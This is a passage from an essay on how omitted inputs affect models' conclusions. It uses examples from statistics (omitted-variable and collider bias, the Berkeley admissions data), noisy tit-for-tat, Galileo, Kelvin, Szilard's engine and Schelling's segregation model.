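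*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula from linear models to a much wider range. It compares a "short" regression, which leaves out the unobserved factors, with a "long" one that would include them. The gap between the two is again a product, and it depends on how much of the outcome and of the presumed cause the missing factors explain, and on whether the resulting errors are correlated.

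In one of their examples, leaving out a factor does no harm even though it affects both the cause and the outcome. The factor *U* varies symmetrically around zero, the cause is *U* squared, and the outcome is some multiple of the cause plus *U*. So *U* completely determines the cause and accounts for everything in the outcome that the cause does not. But values of 3 and −3 give the same cause and shift the outcome by equal amounts in opposite directions. These shifts cancel on average, so the short regression, which omits *U*, still estimates the effect of the cause correctly.

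Chernozhukov and colleagues also use the formula for sensitivity analysis, which bounds the error when nobody can measure the missing factors. Suppose a researcher is confident that these factors explain at most 10 per cent of the variation in the cause that the measured factors leave unexplained. The estimate can then be wrong by at most a third of the ratio of the outcome's unexplained spread to the cause's unexplained spread. The researcher has to justify the 10 per cent from knowledge of the subject.

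### A reversal at Berkeley

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35 per cent of the women, a gap too large to be due to chance. The gap was even wider in the six largest departments combined.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
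| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and men led by only 3 or 4 points in the other two. The combined figures leave out the department, which was strongly related to both an applicant's chance of admission and whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Departments A and B admitted more than 60 per cent of their applicants, while F admitted 6 per cent. About half of the men applied to A or B, compared with 7 per cent of the women. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend holds within groups but disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

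Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, compare the sexes by applying each sex's admission rate in a department to everyone who applied there. The average rate is then 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. The women's advantage in these six departments comes from department A. Without it, the average is 33 per cent for both sexes. The first analysis of the whole graduate school, in 1975, did find a small bias in favour of women, but the disappearance of the large gap in favour of men is the firmer result.

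Separating the departments shows how each one treated its applicants, but not why so few women applied to A and B. If teachers or advisers had steered women elsewhere, an applicant's sex would have affected the chance of admission partly through the choice of department, and someone interested in the total effect would want the combined figures.

### Why adding every variable is no cure

Controlling for every variable on file, as a careful researcher might decide to do after seeing the Berkeley figures, can create a bias in an analysis that had none. Suppose two fair coins are tossed many times, and only the pairs with at least one head are kept. If the first coin shows tails, the second must show heads, but if the first shows heads, the second shows heads only half the time. The coins don't influence each other, but the selection has made their results correlated. Whether a pair contains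 a head is a common effect of both coins, and statisticians call such a variable a collider.

Controlling for a collider in a regression has the same effect as selecting on it. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example in which each unit of *X* raises *Z* by 0.20, and *X* and *Z* both affect *Y*, the collider. Regressing *Z* on *X* alone recovers the 0.20, but adding *Y* to the regression changes the coefficient on *X* to −0.19.

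This mistake is easy to make because the larger regression can predict better. *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) therefore says that researchers who only want accurate predictions may include a common effect, but those who want to know what a treatment does should normally leave it out.

Collider bias may explain some long-standing medical puzzles. Smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight, and small babies die more often than large ones. Yet among small babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers didn't. A small baby whose mother didn't smoke must be small for some other reason, which may be more dangerous than smoking. *Regression and Causality* (2020) lists this birthweight paradox among the popular examples of collider bias, along with the finding that obesity sometimes appears to protect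 patients.

How much harm colliders do in ordinary research is less clear. A common rule tells researchers to control for anything they measured before the treatment began, and *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) describes a continuing debate about whether collider bias is large enough to undermine that rule. The bias might affect even the comparison within Berkeley's departments. If an applicant's choice of department depended on both sex and academic strength, the 108 women who applied to department A may have been unusually strong candidates. Their 82 per cent admission rate would then be weak evidence of how the department treated men and women with equal qualifications. Researchers have to know or assume what causes what before deciding which variables to control for.

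### Tit-for-tat with and without mistakes

In a straight-line regression, a small omission causes little error because the bias shrinks steadily as the product *b*₂*d* shrinks. Some models behave differently, such as a well-known game that anyone can check by hand.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. But when the same two people play many rounds, each can respond to the other's earlier moves, which gives both a reason to cooperate.

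The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament of the repeated game in 1979. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the rules and scores. Each of 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It scored the most points, averaging 504 a match, compared with the 600 that two constant cooperators would each earn. Axelrod published an analysis and held a second tournament with 63 programs, which tit-for-tat also won. He attributed its success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear", where "nice" means never the first to defect. Social scientists have since recommended tit-for-tat in hundreds of publications as a way to handle conflicts between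 two parties.

Axelrod's tournaments left out mistakes. A program that chose to cooperate always did so, whereas people sometimes press the wrong button or miss a message. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat, and in one round Ann defects by accident. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting, each earning 5 points one round and 0 the next, until one of them makes another mistake. That second mistake may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting.

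A chain with four states gives the long-run result. Write CD for a round in which Ann cooperates and Bob defects, and likewise CC, DC and DD. Without mistakes, tit-for-tat swaps the two letters every round, so CC and DD repeat themselves while CD and DC alternate. Now let each player's intended move flip with some small probability *e*, independently of the other's. If the four states are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next, because swapping letters only exchanges CD with DC, and random flips move the pair into each state as often as out of it. Since mistakes can eventually take the pair from any state to any other, this even split is the only stable one, and the pair approaches it from any starting point. Ann's long-run average is therefore

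(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

The long-run average is the same whether players make one mistake in a million moves or one in ten. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, point out that two players who moved at random would do equally well. The average jumps to 3 only when the error rate is exactly zero. The game therefore breaks Laymon's condition that a system's behaviour should approach the ideal behaviour as the system approaches the ideal.

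Short games largely avoid the decline because it is gradual. In round *n*, the chance that a given player cooperates is ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ, which falls from near 1 towards ½. With one mistake in 100 moves, the first mistake by either player comes after about 50 rounds on average, so most ten-round games have none. The table gives the average points per round, counting from the first round, for two tit-for-tat players.

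| Length of game | No mistakes | One mistake in 1,000 moves | One mistake in 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 3 | 2.99 | 2.94 |
| 200 rounds | 3 | 2.90 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 rounds | 3 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 rounds | 3 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| No end | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Game theorists identified the weakness soon after Axelrod's tournaments. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat does drastically worse when players make mistakes, however rarely, and that forgiving some defections fixes this without inviting exploitation. Suppose that Ann and Bob each forgive a defection one time in three. If one move in 100 is a mistake, they average about 2.97 points a round in the long run. A player who always defected against one of them would get 5 points a third of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2.33, which is less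 than the 3 from cooperating.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced a generous version of tit-for-tat in 1992. In the evolutionary simulations of their 1993 paper, *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, a rival strategy did unexpectedly well. It repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Suppose Ann and Bob both use it and Ann defects by accident. She earns 5 and defects again, while Bob earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1 and switch, so they are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. The strategy's weakness is that it keeps returning to cooperation with someone who always defects. Such a partner averages 3 against it, as much as they would earn by cooperating.

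Noise also matters when people play. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar report experiments in which accidental errors reduced cooperation when a participant's partner followed strict tit-for-tat. They recommend that the partner be more generous.

### Other inputs that Axelrod's tournaments held fixed

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the 63 programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs and a related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so Axelrod's result was the most likely one under his rules but far from certain. When the researchers gave each move a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. This fits the derivation,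 which implies that two tit-for-tat players would earn only about 2.52 points a round over 151 rounds, the average match length in that tournament. Knight and colleagues add that the noisy contest is not quite fair to the original entrants, many of whom would have planned for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

The tournament's format was another overlooked input. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these 756,756 contests, while another of the nice programs won 30 per cent. When the programs were ranked by matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat came last, because a program that only copies its opponent can never outscore that opponent. Points are a reasonable measure if the aim is to do well oneself,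 but Axelrod didn't justify his choice of either points or format.

The choice of opponents may matter most. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports on about 45,600 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies. Some had noise, some had matches of unpredictable length, and some had both or neither. Tit-for-tat was not among the top 15 in any of these four types, and no strategy did well in all of them. An earlier analysis of these tournaments, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), found that tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the field in contests without noise. Many of the leaders had an advantage there because their designers had used machine learning to train them against strategies from the same collection. Still, the winners were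 often a little envious and a little clever, which counts against Axelrod's advice not to be envious or too clever. His advice to start by cooperating and to retaliate against defection held up better, though more generosity helped when mistakes were common.

Omitted inputs can also interact. In many real exchanges, people take turns rather than moving simultaneously. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* compares the two arrangements for players who remember only the last round. The same strategies sustain cooperation in both when players make no errors, but the predictions differ when errors occur, and win-stay, lose-shift is then stable only if players move simultaneously. A modeller who tested turn-taking in an error-free game would have found no effect and might have concluded that it was safe to ignore. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*,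 had already concluded from a review of the field that changing any of the game's many parameters changes the outcome.

### Four kinds of omission

It is useful to sort omissions by what happens to the conclusion when someone puts the missing input back, which is what de-idealization does.

| What changes | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The input has no effect on the outcome, or it doesn't move with the cause and doesn't alter the direct effect | The colour of a pendulum's bob |
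| The size of the effect | The indirect effect adds to the direct one, or opposes it but is smaller | Widening a road when *k* is 0.5 |
| The sign of the effect | The indirect effect opposes the direct one and is larger | Tutoring that takes pupils out of class |
| The kind of outcome | Even a trace of the input leads to different behaviour | Mistakes in an endless game of tit-for-tat |

Whether an input can safely be left out depends on the question. For example, a mistake rate of one in 1,000 barely affects a ten-round game but ruins an endless one.

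A derivation cannot show which row a real case belongs in. Algebra proves that the tutoring slope is −1 if *d* is 0.6, but only attendance records can show whether *d* is 0.6. Likewise, the figure of 2.25 applies to two neighbours only if they deal with each other for long enough and never talk over a misunderstanding, and the four-state chain cannot show whether those conditions hold.

This limit applies to critics of a model as much as to its defenders. Whatever the direct effect, a critic can reverse the conclusion by inventing an omitted input whose indirect effect is twice as large and in the opposite direction. This is Pfleiderer's theoretical cherry-picking in reverse, and it is just as easy. To show that the omission matters in the real case, the critic has to measure how strongly the missing input affects the outcome and how much that input changes when the cause changes.

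## Case histories from physics: falling bodies, the age of the Earth and a one-molecule engine

Physicists can sometimes test an old argument by measuring what its author left out. Many capable people accepted Galileo's argument about joined stones, Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age and Leo Szilard's analysis of a one-molecule engine. Galileo's conclusion is right for a vacuum, Kelvin's main estimate was too small by a factor of about 45, and specialists still disagree about Szilard's engine.

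### Galileo's joined stones

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo imagined tying a large stone to a small one to argue against Aristotle's rule that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights. If the large stone falls at a speed of 8 and the small one at 4, the tied pair should fall at less than 8, because the small stone slows the large one, but also at more than 8, because the pair weighs more than the large stone alone. Galileo concluded that the rule contradicts itself and that large and small stones fall at the same speed.

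The argument is short, needs no apparatus and reaches the same conclusion as modern textbooks. But it treats the tied pair as a single body with a single weight, and an Aristotelian could object that two stones on a string are still two bodies. The philosopher Tamar Gendler defended Galileo against this kind of objection in *Galileo and the Indispensability of Scientific Thought Experiment* (1998). If it mattered whether the stones counted as one body or two, their speed would have to change at some point as somebody tightened the string or added glue. Readers who picture the stones find that incredible, and Gendler thinks they are right to. She thinks picturing the stones draws on knowledge that people have from handling objects but have never put into words, so a written-out argument of the kind Norton recommends loses some of the support for Galileo's conclusion.

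David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg replied in *Galileo and Prior Philosophy* (2004) that bodies in some real situations do fall at speeds proportional to their weights. A rule that holds in some real situations cannot be self-contradictory. In a thick liquid such as honey, for example, a small ball soon reaches a steady speed at which drag balances its weight. For slow balls of equal size, drag is proportional to speed, so the steady speed is proportional to weight. If two hollow balls of the same size are filled with enough lead shot to weigh 8 and 4 units, the heavier ball's steady speed is twice the lighter one's, ignoring buoyancy and the weight of the shells.

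| What falls through the honey | Weight | Number of balls meeting drag | Steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heavy ball | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| The light ball | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Both balls, joined by a long thread | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| One ball holding all the shot | 12 | 1 | 12 |

In the honey, both of Galileo's predictions come true, but for different objects. The tied pair falls more slowly than the heavy ball, and the ball with all the shot falls faster. These results don't contradict each other, because speed depends on drag as well as weight. Pouring in more shot adds only weight, while tying on a second ball also adds drag. Galileo's reasoning would wrongly imply that the first two balls fall through the honey at the same speed.

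The tied-stones passage therefore omits one input, the resistance of the medium. Galileo addressed it later in the same dialogue, where he compared falls through different media, argued that differences in speed shrink as the medium gets thinner, and extrapolated to empty space. This is a good argument of the kind Laymon's condition allows, but it rests on observations of bodies in water and air.

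Even for objects falling in a vacuum, Galileo's argument about tied stones proves less than he wanted. Brown's remark about colour applies to materials as well. If gravity pulled harder on a kilogram of gold than on a kilogram of wood, the two tied together would fall at a speed in between, without any contradiction. The argument rules out a law in which weight alone fixes the speed, and it makes it hard to believe that two identical bricks would fall faster when glued together. But it cannot show that different materials fall at the same rate, so physicists had to test that. The French satellite MICROSCOPE compared how titanium and platinum fall in orbit and found no difference to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

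An Aristotelian might also have asked why a fall without resistance was the case that mattered, since nobody had ever seen one. The philosopher James McAllister, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that thought experiments count as evidence "only historically and locally", among people who accept the premises that make them evidence. Galileo's readers had to accept that removing the air would reveal how bodies really fall. Modern readers accept this without noticing, so the argument probably seems more complete to them than it is.

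### Kelvin's cooling Earth

William Thomson, the physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, believed that geologists had ignored thermodynamics by allowing the Earth almost unlimited time. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), he set a limit by treating the planet as a hot solid that loses heat only by conduction. Rock gets warmer with depth, but as a hot solid cools, its cold outer layer thickens and the temperature rises less steeply. Thomson could therefore estimate the Earth's age from how steeply its temperature rises with depth.

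Suppose all the rock starts at a temperature *T* above that of the surface, and the surface then stays cold. Let *v* be the temperature at depth *x* after a time *t*, measured from the surface temperature, and let *κ* be the rock's thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly temperature differences even out. Joseph Fourier's equation for conduction is

∂*v*/∂*t* = *κ* ∂²*v*/∂*x*².

For this starting point the solution is *v* = *T* erf(*x* / 2√(*κt*)), where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. For small *u*, erf(*u*) is close to 2*u*/√π, so near the surface *v* is close to *Tx*/√(π*κt*). The temperature gradient at the surface, *G*, is therefore *T*/√(π*κt*), and rearranging gives

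*t* = *T*² / (π*κG*²).

Kelvin took *T* as 7,000 °F, *G* as 1 °F for every 50 feet, and *κ* as 400 square feet a year, from measurements on rocks near Edinburgh. These values give an age of 7,000² / (π × 400 × 0.02²), or about 97 million years. *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* gives 98 million, with a range of 20 to 400 million to allow for poor data.

Kelvin examined his idealizations more carefully than many modellers do. He had treated the ground as flat, but he calculated that the cooling would reach only 568 miles down in 1,000 million years and concluded that the Earth's curvature hardly mattered. He judged it extremely improbable that chemical reactions were heating the interior. He also knew that his formula would be useless if the interior were liquid, because currents carry heat much faster than conduction does, and he gave reasons for thinking that the Earth had solidified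 before its surface began to cool. Experiments had shown that molten rock shrinks by about 20 per cent as it freezes, so an early crust would have cracked and sunk. His work on the planet's rigidity also suggested that it was stiffer than glass and probably stiffer than steel.

A separate estimate of the Sun's age made the result more credible. Kelvin had calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years if its energy came from gravity, the only plausible source then known. In 1893 the American geologist Clarence King used new melting experiments to reduce the estimate of the Earth's age to 24 million years, close to the 15 or 20 million that physicists by then allowed for the Sun's age. In a reply reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin came close to accepting King's figure and quoted King's view that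 the agreement put the burden of proof on anyone who argued for a longer past.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so better data had moved the estimate further from the truth. Kelvin had chosen a high melting temperature to avoid underestimating the age, and the experiments showed that basalt melts at less than a third of that temperature. Since the estimated age *t* is proportional to the square of the melting temperature *T*, the correction cut the age severely, and allowing for the pressure at depth restored only part of the loss. Geologists had mostly settled for 100 million years by then. Archibald Geikie complained, in a passage from *Nature* reprinted in the newspaper article *Geological Time*, that the physicists kept cutting slices off even that, as remorselessly as King Lear's daughters.

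### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the flaw in 1894. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) describes how he first tried to persuade Kelvin in private, then wrote to *Nature* in 1895. Perry said it was hopeless to look for a mistake in Kelvin's calculation, so he looked at the assumptions. If heat moved much more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the interior would keep heating the underside of a thin, solid outer layer. That layer would stop thickening, and the temperature gradient at the surface could stay steep for billions of years.

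A rough calculation with Kelvin's numbers shows how much a well-mixed interior lengthens the Earth's cooling time. Suppose the Earth has radius *R* and a solid lid of thickness *L*, and currents keep the interior below the lid at a uniform temperature. Heat escapes at a rate proportional to *T*/*L*, where *T* is the temperature difference across the lid. *T* then falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in a time *RL*/(3*κ*), where *κ* is the thermal diffusivity. For a 50-kilometre lid, this takes about 2.9 billion years. Kelvin's gradient of about 36 °C per kilometre would make the rock under that lid about 1,800 °C hotter than the surface today. Cooling to that point from Kelvin's starting temperature of about 3,900 °C would take 2.2 billion years, compared with 97 million in his model. Perry's calculation for a 50-kilometre lid allowed any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

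Kelvin answered only part of Perry's argument. Perry had suggested several ways the interior might carry heat better, including that rock might conduct better when hot. Kelvin cited laboratory measurements in which heating barely changed the conductivity of basalt and marble and lowered that of three other minerals. He was right about conductivity, but rock can also carry heat by flowing, and measurements on small samples did not rule this out.

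Kelvin's evidence for a rigid Earth did not rule out slow flow inside it either, because the tides that had convinced him rise and fall within hours. Perry pointed out that mine passages slowly close up and that rock layers wrinkle over long periods, so a planet could be as stiff as steel for a day and still flow over millions of years. Kelvin himself had demonstrated such a material by putting corks under a layer of shoemaker's wax and bullets on top. Within a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk. He used the demonstration to illustrate the ether, the medium physicists then thought carried light, but never applied it to the Earth.

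### The wrong missing input

England and colleagues argue that the discovery of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, did not refute Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, because adding that heat to his model hardly changes the result. Most people who know the story think he failed because he did not know about radioactivity. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, writes that its discovery "destroyed the basis for Kelvin's calculations". It did refute his assumption that no unknown source of heat existed.

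Radioactive decay in the Earth releases about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly half of the heat now flowing out of the planet. But the sources are spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick, and in 100 million years conduction can bring heat up only from the top 100 kilometres or so, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. If the sources were evenly spread, that layer would supply 5 per cent of a half, or between 2 and 3 per cent, of the heat reaching the surface. England and colleagues report that a more careful calculation, using the actual distribution of the sources, gives much the same answer. Even with radioactive heat included, ages above 100 million years do not fit the measured temperature gradients.

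Radioactivity is a large source of heat in the real Earth, but leaving it out of Kelvin's model of a solid Earth barely changed his estimate of the planet's age. It matters far more in Perry's model, where currents can carry heat up from every depth. A critic who added radioactivity to Kelvin's model, saw little change and stopped there would have wrongly concluded that Kelvin's estimate was sound.

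Physics Today's *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists* also identifies the restriction to conduction as the main error, and adds that the Earth would very likely convect even without radioactive heat. It notes that Kelvin's tens of millions of years are roughly the typical age of the ocean floor. His formula works well for that floor, which forms hot at volcanic ridges and cools as it moves away. Treating it as a simple slab cooling by conduction accounts for the depth of most of the sea bed. The model fails for very young floor, where seawater circulates through the rock, and for floor older than 80 or 90 million years. Geophysicists have learned about both kinds of heat transport from how far the model is off.

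In 1904 Ernest Rutherford lectured on radioactive heat with the elderly Kelvin in the audience, and he tactfully said that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age provided nobody discovered a new source of heat. Rutherford recalled that Kelvin beamed at him. England and colleagues suspect that people accepted the popular account uncritically because the story was so pleasing and its teller so eminent.

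Perry's contemporaries were not much more careful with his argument. Biologists welcomed his conclusion that Kelvin could be wrong but admitted they could not follow the reasoning. Geologists took it as proof that their intuition was more reliable than simple physics, although their own estimates had often been worse than Kelvin's. Hardly anyone pursued his idea that the Earth's interior flows. England and colleagues think that if scientists had done so, they might have accepted continental drift decades earlier. This is speculation, but a main objection to drift was that solid rock could not move that way.

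### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1871 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that could follow single molecules. It could open and close a small door inside a box of gas so that fast molecules gathered on one side and slow ones on the other, heating one side and cooling the other without doing any work. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out because total entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out, does not fall except in brief chance fluctuations. Physicists have tried ever since to explain what would stop the being, which others later named Maxwell's demon.

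Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule in 1929. A box at temperature *T* holds a single molecule, and an operator slides a partition into the middle, trapping the molecule in one half. The operator finds out which half, then attaches a weight to the partition so that its movement will raise the weight. The molecule bounces against the partition and pushes it across the empty half, losing a little energy with each push and regaining it from the warm walls. When the partition reaches the end of the box, the operator removes it and repeats the cycle.

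A one-molecule gas in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The work done as it expands from half the box to the whole is

*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2,

with the integral running from *V*/2 to *V*. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The amount is tiny, but the engine would turn heat from its surroundings entirely into work for as long as anyone ran it. Szilard proposed that finding the molecule must create at least *k* ln 2 of entropy, just enough to save the second law. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett moved the cost elsewhere. On their account the operator can locate the molecule for nothing, but must record the answer, and erasing that record later creates the *k* ln 2. This cost of erasure is called Landauer's principle.

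In *The Worst Thought Experiment*, Norton argues that both explanations leave out the thermal motion of the machine's own parts. Warm objects jiggle, and parts light enough to respond to one molecule jiggle violently. The partition has an average thermal energy of *kT*/2 along its direction of travel, so a partition of mass *m* has a typical speed of √(*kT*/*m*). Physicists usually make it massless so that moving it takes no work, but its thermal speed then grows without limit as *m* approaches zero. *The Broken Engine of Szilard* (2014) raises a similar objection to the expansion, which cannot proceed once the piston has thermal fluctuations of its own.

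Norton also cites a general result from his earlier paper *All Shook Up* (Norton 2013). At molecular scales, a fluctuation can always undo a step that has just finished. To make the finished state *r* times as probable as the starting state, a process must create at least *k* ln *r* of entropy. Even a modest ratio of 20 to 1 requires 3.0*k*, compared with the 0.69*k* that Szilard, Landauer and Bennett were trying to account for, and the engine must complete several such steps.

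Marian Smoluchowski had given the same kind of explanation in 1912. He considered a light trapdoor that molecules push open from one side and slam shut from the other, and found that its own thermal motion would make it flap and let molecules through in both directions. Szilard knew this work and mentioned the piston's agitation, but suggested imagining a piston heavy and fast enough to make its agitation negligible. Norton objects that such a piston is far from the equilibrium that a thermodynamically reversible expansion requires.

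Szilard's argument for his figure has a further weakness, since he first calculated the entropy produced by measurement by assuming that the second law holds. The law requires only that entropy arise somewhere in the engine's cycle, so it fixes the amount produced by measurement only if every other step produces none. Reasoning back from a trusted law can be sound when there is only one unknown to settle. The Flemish mathematician Simon Stevin, for example, asked whether a chain draped over a frictionless wedge would slide, and imagined joining its ends with extra links hanging underneath. If the loop slid at all, it would slide for ever, which he considered impossible, so the chain must be in balance. Szilard did try to support his figure with a separate measuring device, but later writers found its details obscure and did not use them.

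Norton thinks a coincidence is much of the reason people found the engine convincing. The *k* ln 2 in the engine matches the two possible answers to "left or right?", and the same formula measures information in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The match is better than Norton's account suggests. If the operator inserts the partition a quarter of the way along, he gains *kT* ln 4 a quarter of the time and *kT* ln(4/3) otherwise. The average, 0.56*kT*, is again *kT* times Shannon's measure for those odds, and this holds wherever the partition goes. But all these versions assume that the partition takes no work to insert and that the piston moves exactly as intended, so their agreement doesn't answer the objection about fluctuations.

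Defenders of Landauer's principle reply that it sets a minimum for erasure, so extra dissipation elsewhere in a machine cannot contradict it. Bennett, replying in 2003 to earlier criticism, accepted that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law but maintained that it still helps to explain why the demon fails. Defenders also cite laboratory tests. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a laser to give a microscopic glass bead in water two resting places, so that its position stored one bit. When they erased the bit slowly, the average heat released approached *kT* ln 2. In 2014 Jukka Koski and colleagues operated a Szilard engine with a single electron and extracted about *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit of information.

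Norton rejects the claim that the 2012 experiment confirmed the principle. The experiment measured the heat that the bead gave to the water but left out what the laser and its controls used, which was vastly more. The bead's own heat is a sensible quantity to measure when designing a memory, and the experiments are good evidence that theorists can calculate it. But when explaining why no demon can work, leaving out the controls repeats the omission in Szilard's story, because the controls are part of the demon. Norton is more convincing on this second point, since the trapdoor fails without anybody measuring or erasing anything in an obvious sense, and fluctuations explain why.

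### Grading by hindsight

All three cases are famous partly because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often thought experiments mislead. Norton says in a note that thought experiments in science are generally illuminating or at least harmless, while those in philosophy are a source of deception, but he doesn't count cases in either field. Estimating the rate would require a list compiled without regard to outcomes, such as every thought experiment in one journal over a decade, and most of the entries would be hard to judge as sound or misleading.

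Hindsight also makes the omitted input look easier to find than it was. In 1862 Kelvin listed possible complications, including chemical heating, melting, curvature and currents, and gave a reason for setting each one aside. Most of the reasons were good. The bad one concerned the solid interior and relied on real measurements made over too short a time. Even after scientists knew the correct age, they spent most of a century wrongly blaming Kelvin's error on radioactivity. They did so because radioactivity was real, was missing from his model and seemed to correct the age in the right direction. People could repeat that explanation without rerunning Kelvin's calculation with the radioactive heat included.

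## Case histories from social science: segregation, shared pastures and diverse teams

Social scientists can rarely settle an argument by measuring what a model left out, the way physicists eventually did with Kelvin's model of the Earth. But they can add the missing factor to the model or test its effect on people in a laboratory. Critics have done this with three very simple models whose conclusions spread far beyond their own fields: Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, Garrett Hardin's shared pasture, and Lu Hong and Scott Page's argument that diverse teams can beat teams of the best individuals.

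### Schelling's checkerboard

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling asked how much separation between two groups could come from individual choices alone. He scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 208 squares. A counter's neighbours were the counters on the eight squares around it. If too few of them shared its colour, he moved it to the nearest vacant square where enough did. Each move could leave other counters with too few neighbours of their own colour, so he continued until every counter had enough.

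In one run, he required at least half of a counter's neighbours to match its colour, so every counter would have been satisfied with an even mix. At the start, 43 counters fell short of this, and on average about half of a counter's neighbours were its own colour. By the end, about four-fifths were, and the share of counters with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from about 10 to 40 per cent. A different order of moves separated the colours even more.

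The popular version of this result shows more segregation than Schelling found. In NetLogo's *Segregation*, a computer version of the model, each agent needs at least 30 per cent of its neighbours to match it, and on average about 70 per cent end up matching. When Schelling's agents needed about one-third, he found only slight separation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, or under 60 per cent. Rounding probably explains part of the difference. Thirty per cent of eight neighbours is 2.4, so a NetLogo agent with eight neighbours needs three like itself, whereas under Schelling's one-third rule it needed only two.

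If all eight squares are occupied and each neighbour is equally likely to be either colour, the binomial formula gives the share of counters that are discontented at the start.

| Rule | Like neighbours needed out of eight | Discontented at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling's "about one-third" | 2 | 3.5% |
| 30 per cent | 3 | 14% |
| One-half | 4 | 36% |

The rule that sounds mildest therefore starts with four times as many movers as Schelling's one-third.

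Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, simulated 54 versions of the moving rules and traced the separation to a chain reaction, in which a few discontented agents move and unsettle the others. Chain reactions start more easily in small neighbourhoods, because chance produces more lopsided mixtures in them. With Schelling's eight neighbouring squares, the colours began to separate at a threshold of about 30 per cent. When neighbourhoods extended ten squares in every direction, the threshold was usually between 35 and 50 per cent. If each agent in a random mixture had 200 neighbours, fewer than one agent in ten million would start with under 30 per cent of them sharing its colour, so a 30 per cent rule would give almost nobody a reason to move.

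Only 14 of the 54 versions behaved as the textbooks describe, with the colours mixing at low thresholds and separating at high ones. In 20 versions the colours separated as the threshold rose and then mixed again as it rose further, because agents with very strong preferences could find no square that satisfied them. Ten versions never separated, and the behaviour of the other ten depended on how far agents searched. Boke and colleagues call the last three groups' odd behaviour at high thresholds a coordination failure. It disappears if agents may move to any better square instead of only to a fully satisfactory one. This change is sensible because people do settle for improvements. Without that independent reason, discarding the versions that fail to reproduce Schelling's result would be another way of choosing a model for its conclusion.

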